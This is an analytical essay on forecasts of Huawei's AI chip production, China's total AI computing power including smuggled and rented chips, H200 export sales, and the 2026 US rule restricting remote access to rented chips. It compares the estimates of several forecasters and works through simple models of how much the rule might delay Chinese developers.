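Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of American controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Nvidia's report cited what seems to be the same stockpile as 2 to 3 million AI chips, and an official who read that as a count of finished 910Cs would have overestimated the stockpile by a factor of two. The researcher Lennart Heim told The Wire China that the stockpile was a sign of Huawei's weakness, because a company able to make so many chips at home would not have needed TSMC.

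By late 2025 Huawei was running short of memory. China had procured 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, between the announcement of American limits on memory exports and the deadline for complying with them. That was enough for about 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. A forecaster who assumed that the limits would restrict Huawei's output immediately would have predicted the effect about a year too early.

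Whether Kessler was wrong also depends on where the parts came from. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascends in 2025 is four times his ceiling, but a teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. By "production capacity", Kessler could have meant only chips made entirely from Chinese parts. In that case he was probably right, since Patel and colleagues expected China's own memory to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs even in 2026. He could also have meant chips with Chinese dies and memory from anywhere. In that case he was probably far too low, because they expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for at least half a million 910Cs.

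SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 was almost identical to Epoch AI's later estimate, and Nvidia's forecast was 25 percent above that estimate. All three figures are outsiders' estimates, and the close match is reassuring only if Epoch AI reached its figure independently.

### The same forecasts in a common unit

In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an analysis for the Institute for Progress think tank, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) calculate that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C. The H100 and H200 have the same processing power, so one 910C equals about 0.76 H100-equivalents. McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would amount to 5.3 percent of the processing power of all the chips Nvidia made in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips that year. These figures are enough to convert the lowest and highest forecasts.

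| Forecast for 2025 | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's number of chips | Compared with Nvidia's processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler: 200,000 | 150,000 | 4% | 1.3% |
| Nvidia: 1 million | 760,000 | 22% | 6.6% |

The calculation treats every Ascend as a 910C, which overstates Huawei's processing power because some were weaker 910Bs. Nvidia's forecast made Huawei look like a serious rival by number of chips, with more than a fifth of Nvidia's output, but Huawei's chips had only about a fifteenth of the processing power of Nvidia's, too little to meet global demand. The fivefold disagreement between the forecasts therefore hardly matters to the claim about the world market.

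It matters more within China, where it should be compared with what Chinese companies had been buying. Epoch AI's earlier article estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024. If all of them had been H20s, their combined processing power would have been about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would have come close to that total under Kessler's low forecast and been more than four times as large under Nvidia's. This comparison overstates Huawei's ability to meet Chinese demand, because the H20 is better at running finished models than its processing power suggests and demand was growing fast.

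### A forecast that missed the workaround

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. Without foreign memory, they wrote, it could not make even a million Ascends, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends. It consists of

- 750,000 of a new model, the 950PR, with slower memory that is not HBM
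- 430,000 910Cs, with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in
- 240,000 of another new model, the 950DT, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

SemiAnalysis was thus nearly right about how many Ascends Chinese HBM could support. Huawei exceeded the forecast mostly by designing a chip, the 950PR, that didn't need HBM. It has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it mainly for processing users' prompts, a stage that requires a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. A forecast based on the supply of a scarce part also needs to estimate whether engineers will design products that don't use it.

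Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents of processing power and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Khan and colleagues had forecast that all Chinese chipmakers together would reach 1 to 2 percent of American production. They expected Nvidia to account for 63 percent of American production, so Huawei's output alone would be about 2.4 percent of the American total, slightly above their range. Epoch AI's estimate was made before the year ended, and it matches a report of what Huawei expects to ship, but that report doesn't record actual deliveries.

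Epoch AI has also published forecasts for later years. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggles in ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent. These conditional forecasts are more useful to an official than Nvidia's warning because they include dates and show how much depends on enforcement. They will be difficult to score, however, because that requires knowing how much memory smugglers delivered.

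### Would American chips replace Huawei's or add to them?

Suppose that Chinese buyers prefer H200s to Huawei's chips. The amount of Huawei's computing power that imports displace is then

displaced = max(0, H + N − D)

where H is what Huawei can make, N is what China imports from Nvidia and D is what buyers want in total, all in the same unit. With invented numbers, let D be 2 million H100-equivalents and N be 500,000. If Huawei can make 600,000, imports displace nothing and China's total rises from 600,000 to 1.1 million. If Huawei can make 1.8 million, the same imports displace 300,000 and add only 200,000.

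The claim that American sales will displace Huawei in the short run depends on a high forecast of Huawei's output. Kessler's forecast of 200,000 chips was too low to support that claim. He still defended the sale in January 2026, arguing that it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Khan and colleagues argued that H200 sales would add to China's total AI computing power, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. They also expected Beijing to guarantee sales of Chinese chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips, so Huawei would find buyers for everything it made regardless of US policy. They estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce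 that ratio to less than 7, and to little more than 1 in the most extreme scenario.

Huang's argument is mostly about the longer run. TNOnline's *No Congresso dos EUA, CEO da Nvidia defende leis* reports that, in testimony prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, he said restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand and develop rival technology. He has also argued that sales would make Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in January. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recounts that he wrote that China was determined to develop its own chip industry, which would take many years, and that American chips would give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China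 and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

A ban might help Huawei if Beijing directed Huawei's chips to skilled developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve the software that runs on them. Khan and colleagues considered this possibility but thought it would make little difference while Huawei couldn't increase its supply. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly with help from Huawei's engineers. Washington was licensing H200 exports by then, so the release supports the idea that skilled developers would work on Huawei's software, but not that an American ban was needed to make them do so.

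### What forecasters expected China to buy

The AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire new chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of about 320,000 B300s (90 percent interval: 150,000 to 600,000). The B300 is a leading Blackwell chip. He expected about 60 percent of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s and about 25 percent from Chinese-made Ascends. He expected the rest to come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that manufacturers abroad had illegally made for Huawei.

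If China had imported no H200s and everything else had gone as he expected, the total would have been 128,000 B300-equivalents. That is below the lower end of his interval, so he evidently thought a near-total block was unlikely.

Similarly, the market research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would capture about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, leaving plenty of room for imports. Khan and colleagues noted that Chinese regulators had recently banned imports of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. They still expected Chinese companies to want significant volumes of the H200, because China had no rival to it and had not restricted it. Both opponents and supporters of the sale expected the chips to enter China, though they disagreed about the consequences.

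A few analysts put more weight on Beijing's decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* pointed out after the January rule that China could approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Early in 2026, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to roughly 8 percent in the coming years.

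### What happened in 2026

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By about May, Nvidia had orders but hadn't shipped any chips. Buyers could not comply with both governments, because US rules required them to use H200s only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

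In July the Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials would allow limited purchases for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running them. In August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to Reuters' sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Those chips equal about a fifth of the AI computing power that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes to China. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

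AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in the stockpile would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded most of the stockpile in other quarters or not yet counted it as sold, or the stockpile figure that Reuters heard may be too high.

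Sales were therefore small compared with forecasts, though not zero. Grunewald's forecast implies about 490,000 imported H200s, counting one B300 as 2.5 H200s based on their 8-bit performance. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 each, the total would have been 100,000, about a fifth of the forecast. Smaller quantities also arrived through intermediaries. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. Eight months earlier, TrendForce had projected about half.

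Grunewald's forecast of the total, about 810,000 H100-equivalents with an interval of roughly 380,000 to 1.5 million, may still prove accurate. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production alone at 880,000, more than four times the 200,000 or so that Grunewald expected from Chinese-made Ascends. He overestimated imports and underestimated Huawei, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Scoring only the total would hide how badly wrong he was about where the chips would come from, which is what an export official needs to know.

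### What buyers want and what Beijing allows

The number of H200s that reach Chinese companies can't exceed any of four limits:

purchases = min(W, B, U, S)

W is what the companies want, B what Beijing permits, U what Washington permits and S what Nvidia will ship. Washington's ban kept U close to zero until December 2025, so nobody could observe how large B would be until Washington relaxed its policy. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 then added a limit not directly related to demand or permission in China.

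Evidence about W remained strong throughout. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That price suggests that buyers wanted more chips than they could get, although part of it may have compensated sellers for legal risk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A forecaster who relied on orders and prices would have correctly judged what the companies wanted but not what they would receive.

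Combining Chinese companies' demand and Beijing's limits on purchases in a single forecast can hide the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 500,000 H200s, and there is a 60 percent chance that Beijing will allow them all and a 40 percent chance that it will allow only 50,000. The expected number is 320,000, which is far from either outcome, so an official who plans for it will be unprepared in both cases. It would be better to publish the demand estimate and the probability of a restriction separately, so that readers can later check which was wrong.

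The two forecasts also need different experts, since a chip analyst who can estimate what ByteDance would buy may know little about what Chinese regulators will allow. The bans on the H20 and RTX 6000D were evidence of the regulators' attitude, but both chips were weaker than the H200 and easier for Huawei to replace. Forecasters therefore had some reason to expect regulators to treat the H200 differently, but not enough to consider permission nearly certain.

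### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have sped up as American controls tightened. Huang could cite both as evidence that the controls had backfired.

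Much of the rise in Chinese suppliers' market share could have occurred without any extra production. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell 100 units in China, the domestic share is 50 percent. If foreign sales then fall to 11 and nothing else changes, the domestic share rises to 90 percent. Huawei's production grew from 800,000 to an estimated 1.5 million chips, but many of the new ones are weaker, so total processing power rose only about 45 to 60 percent, depending on how many of the 2025 chips were 910Bs.

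Most of that growth probably began before the H200 decision. JP Morgan estimates, cited by Tom's Hardware, suggest that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, so chips finished in August 2026 entered the factory around the time of the decision. SemiAnalysis reported large new factories for Huawei in September 2025, and Khan and colleagues cite its forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. An analyst could attribute only growth beyond these earlier plans to events in 2026.

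Export controls include measures that may affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on selling finished chips to China may help Huawei by removing a competitor, while limits on memory and manufacturing equipment make it harder for Huawei to take advantage. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Nobody can observe that alternative, and Patel and colleagues favour tighter controls, but McGuire also thinks that equipment controls explain much of Nvidia's lead. Slow growth in Huawei's output would therefore not prove that the sales ban gives Huawei no help, because the limits on memory and equipment could be hiding the ban's effect.

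In 2026, after Washington agreed to allow H200 sales to China, Beijing restricted them, which protected Huawei from competition. Too few H200s arrived to test Huang's forecast that American competition would hold Huawei back, or the prediction by Khan and colleagues that large sales would add to China's computing power and barely slow its chip industry. Beijing's restrictions do support a narrower claim, made by both Khan and colleagues and Amodei, that China would pursue self-sufficiency even when American chips were available.

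Nvidia's halt in November won't provide a clean test either. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-run Global Times that a prolonged halt could speed up the shift to Chinese chips. If Huawei's output jumps in 2027, the possible causes will include the halt, Beijing's import limits, CXMT's growing supply of memory and the factories that SMIC and Huawei were already building in 2025.

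## China's computing power and the 2026 rule on rented chips

Huawei's factories supply only part of the computing power that Chinese companies use. The companies also use chips they bought legally before controls tightened, chips they obtained from smugglers, and chips they rent in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this renting, and the newsletter ChinaTalk forecast how many months the restriction would delay Chinese developers. Such a forecast depends on estimates of how much computing power China has and how much of it is rented, so an error in either estimate leads to an error in the forecast.

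### Counting China's chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published an estimate that Chinese companies own or rent AI chips totaling 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD, mostly from Epoch AI's data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | An earlier estimate for 2024 and a simulation for 2025 |
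| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Units sold, multiplied by each model's speed |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | A simulation of known clusters, with an allowance for unknown ones |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies, and rented capacity is the hardest. Aqib Zakaria, who made the count, gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. The largest uncertainty came from a ByteDance–Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia.

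The published range nearly matches the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million). Adding the ends this way is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90 percent range is narrower, roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. But Zakaria also wrote that he was confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. Taken literally, that allows for 28 million, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates all the leading chip designers had ever produced.

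Zakaria converted each chip to H100s by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. By this measure, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100s, though he thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models. The total is therefore a better guide to how much China can train than to how many users it can serve.

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino made a separate estimate from the demand side, working out how many chips China would need to train and run its models. The basic calculation is

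chips = F / (v × u × t)

where F is the number of operations the models require over a period, v is a chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and t is the length of the period in seconds. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Chinese services process 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, using models with 40 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, they need 8 × 10²⁴ operations a day. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second at its peak. If it averages 10 percent of that, the services need about 460,000 of them, and if it averages 20 percent they need half as many. Outsiders seldom know which is closer.

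Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two men compared results only after finishing. Their agreement makes a gross error somewhat less likely, but it doesn't justify much more precision, because even two fully independent and equally good estimates would together narrow the range by only about 30 percent. The close agreement is also slightly odd, since Zakaria's count includes chips that have burnt out or sit unused, which a calculation from demand would miss.

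A reader suggested a third check in the comments under the article, using a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside China, but it equals only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit numbers.

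### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of the chips that leave legitimate supply chains with an estimate of the chips on sale in China's grey market.

To estimate how many chips were diverted from supply chains, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

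The estimated number of smuggled chips depends largely on the assumed detection rate. If 200,000 of the alleged chips arrived, a detection rate of 80 percent implies 250,000 smuggled chips, while a rate of 10 percent implies 2 million. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has tested whether chip smuggling is detected at a rate similar to either of them.

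For the grey market, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, but their annual sales could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips. This method gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the other method. The researchers then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the indictment evidence. As they acknowledge, this averaging automatically narrows the range. The combined range therefore looks more precise than the evidence behind it.

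Zakaria's figure of 452,000 is lower mainly because he assumed that smugglers brought in more H100s and fewer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as powerful. Both estimates build on one that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made for 2024, so they are not independent. Zakaria's estimate was also sensitive to single events. His median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

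Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, a higher figure than Epoch AI's. That is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s using 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, or about 1.9 million if they are all B200s using 2 kilowatts each. The figure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's because it includes most of 2026, but it comes from data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders can't check.

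Nanos and colleagues take their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that mismatch arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The mismatch shows that servers reach China through other countries, but many of them are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that a substantial share are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server.

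### Why estimates of the rented share differ

Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled computing power as roughly a third of China's total, but that total leaves out rented chips. Adding Zakaria's figure of a million rented H100-equivalents lowers the smuggled share to 23 percent. Estimates of the rented share vary for similar reasons.

| Estimate | Rented share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
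| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 36% | All chips, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 20% | All chips, which implies a total of about 6 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 33% | Chips usable for training leading models, which implies about 3.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, late 2026 | Nearly 25% | China's whole supply |

ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November, only slightly more than in April. The rented share fell because China's total capacity had roughly doubled. If the Institute for Progress, whose figure Hindustan Times reports, assumed a similar amount of rented capacity, its total would be about 5 million. The gap between 20 and 25 percent may therefore come only from different estimates of how many chips China has at home.

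But new chips can hardly explain the whole rise from 2.8 million to 6 million in seven months. Huawei's expected 880,000 for all of 2026 would be little more than a quarter of it. Much of the rest probably comes from revised assumptions, perhaps about smuggling, which the Institute for Progress estimates accounts for a fifth of China's supply.

The figures for rented capacity are also hard to reconcile. According to ChinaTalk, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. If China rented 1.2 million in November, it should have been renting only about 500,000 at the start of the year, half the April estimate. Either that estimate was much too high or the November model counts fewer kinds of renting.

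ChinaTalk also changed its view of what rented chips are good for. In April, Zakaria thought distance made them unsuitable for large-scale training. A reader objected that distance shouldn't matter, which is probably right, since training requires fast links between the chips in a cluster but not between the cluster and the engineers. By November, ChinaTalk considered rented clusters especially useful for training because they are larger than most domestic ones. In the Hindustan Times interview *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. This suggests that the site data may be incomplete, because three sites in Johor account for 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, and Batam accounts for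 most of the rest, which leaves almost nothing for Thailand.

The choice of denominator has a large effect on any forecast. Suppose a rule removes a share f of China's computing power and the remainder grows by a factor of g each year. China then reaches any given level later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

If computing power doubles every year, losing 20 percent of it sets growth back by just under four months, and losing 33 percent sets it back by seven. An official who reads "a fifth" in one article and "a third" in another could therefore expect different results from the same rule, even though both figures describe the same rented chips.

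### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 15 November 2026. According to its press release, BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The Bureau filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

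A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, a Chinese company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule goes by the location of the ultimate parent company, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier counts as knowing about such access if it is aware of a high probability of it, and that the rule also covers anyone who uses rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

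The threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, so operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among them. According to National Law Review, operators also need a licence if they begin renting out chips they already own to a Chinese company. Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies, and makes it harder for foreign chip factories to fill orders from Chinese designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

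Companies that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. VOA reports that guidance dated 1 December confirmed the deadline as 17 February 2027. The Bureau expects about 100 more applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it does not state in the rule which factors it will consider.

The rule has two notable gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to clarify this. It also exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which video a user sees next. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that this exemption requires reporting and excludes systems that incorporate generative models.

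The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not apply to renting out computing power, and it supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. National Law Review reports that the Bureau now says an October 2023 rule had already prohibited renting to Chinese companies. Operators may comply because they fear they could be liable for past leases, but the Bureau's earlier advice would help anyone who challenged its new position in court.

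### Forecasting the delay

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power. Its model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones. It doesn't forecast how good Chinese AI models will be, but ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in computing power, partly because of distillation.

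The most important unknown is the share of rented capacity that the rule will stop, which ChinaTalk calls the rule's effective reach. It accounts for about half the spread in the model's results. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028.

ChinaTalk says that reach depends on the rule's scope, the rate at which the Bureau approves licences, and leakage. A simple way to combine them is

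reach = s × (1 − a) × (1 − l)

where s is the share of rented capacity that the rule covers, a is the share of covered capacity that gets a licence, and l is the share of the remainder that Chinese companies go on using illegally. The two cases below use invented inputs and assume 1.1 months of delay for every 10 points of reach.

| | High reach | Low reach |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule (s) | 95% | 50% |
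| Licensed (a) | 10% | 40% |
| Leaked (l) | 10% | 40% |
| Rented capacity stopped | 77% | 18% |
| Delay at the end of 2028 | 8.5 months | 2 months |

Because the three factors multiply, moderate weaknesses in each can substantially reduce the rule's effect. If the rule covers 80 percent of rented capacity, the Bureau licenses 20 percent of that and 20 percent of the rest leaks, the rule stops only about half of rented capacity. The delay is then 5.6 months, close to the six months in the title of ChinaTalk's article.

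The low-reach case is plausible because one customer appears to rent much of the capacity. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. If the Bureau accepted that most of ByteDance's rented chips were used for these systems, a large part of the capacity would be exempt. ChinaTalk thinks the rule's wording covers nearly all the visible capacity but leaves the Bureau to interpret and verify the exemption. The outcome may therefore be close to one extreme or the other, and a median of six months could describe a case less likely than either.

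Leakage is hard to estimate because some suppliers of rented chips are also suspected of smuggling. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation, has bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent space in Malaysia from the operator of another large Johor site. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, so an estimate of rented capacity based on Megaspeed's imports has to exclude them to avoid counting them twice.

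If the relationship is linear, ChinaTalk's figure of a little over a month per 10 points implies that stopping all the renting would delay China by about 11 months. Under the simple formula given earlier, losing a third of its computing power would delay it by only seven months if the total doubles every year. For the formula to give 11 months, the total would have to grow by only about 55 percent a year, or the rented share would have to reach nearly half by 2028 without the rule.

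It isn't clear that it would have. SemiAnalysis had predicted that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which is slow growth even if newer chips do more with each watt. But ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much computing power as China's entire rented pool. The Bureau returned those applications without a decision. A forecaster who thinks the Bureau would eventually have approved them should expect a longer delay from the new rule than one who thinks it would have kept refusing.

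### Early signs

Companies reacted within days. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers reconsidered a plan to finance chips that Aolani Cloud of Singapore would rent to ByteDance. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out.

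Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas providers, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

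These signs are consistent with high reach, but they don't validate the forecast. The statement about Moonshot applies only to a complete loss of access, which goes beyond even the high-reach case. Existing providers have until February to get licences, so in early December most Chinese tenants could probably still use the chips they were renting. The reactions show how banks and suppliers behave when they don't know how the Bureau will apply the rule. Some may resume business once the Bureau grants the first licences, while others may avoid even deals it would allow.

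Other events around the same time had effects similar to the rule's. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials had expressed concern. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was also late before the rule took effect. Even if the rule makes a model late, how late it is isn't the delay that ChinaTalk forecast, since a developer might respond to a shortage by training a smaller model on time.

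There is also little evidence yet about enforcement. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Fedasiuk thinks that "it is all going to come down to enforcement". Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". If "most" means more than half, this implies a delay of at least five and a half months by ChinaTalk's calculation.

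Chinese companies have several ways to offset some of the loss. Some are looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks middlemen could lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips. About 600,000 H200s, equal to half of the rented pool, are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. If Beijing let them in, they could replace everything lost to a rule that reached 50 percent of that pool. The rule's measured effect therefore depends partly on whether Beijing admits those chips, regardless of how well Washington enforces the rule.

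### Will the rule speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls will only make China self-sufficient sooner. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, doesn't endorse this view, but its scenarios show what would follow if the view were right. Rhodium compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030.

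| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Whether Chinese output grows quickly or slowly, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls caused the fast growth, and looser ones would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The benefit of strict controls would then be temporary. They would still double the lead in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold, because new Chinese factories couldn't make much difference by then. Rhodium Group assumes that American policy doesn't affect the growth of Chinese output, so its figures can't show which outcome is more likely.

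Developers are turning to Chinese chips. Alibaba plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and Moonshot intends to approach Chinese chipmakers about training. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. But DeepSeek started before the rule took effect, and Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic chips by restricting imports of the H200, so only part of this shift can be a response to the rule.

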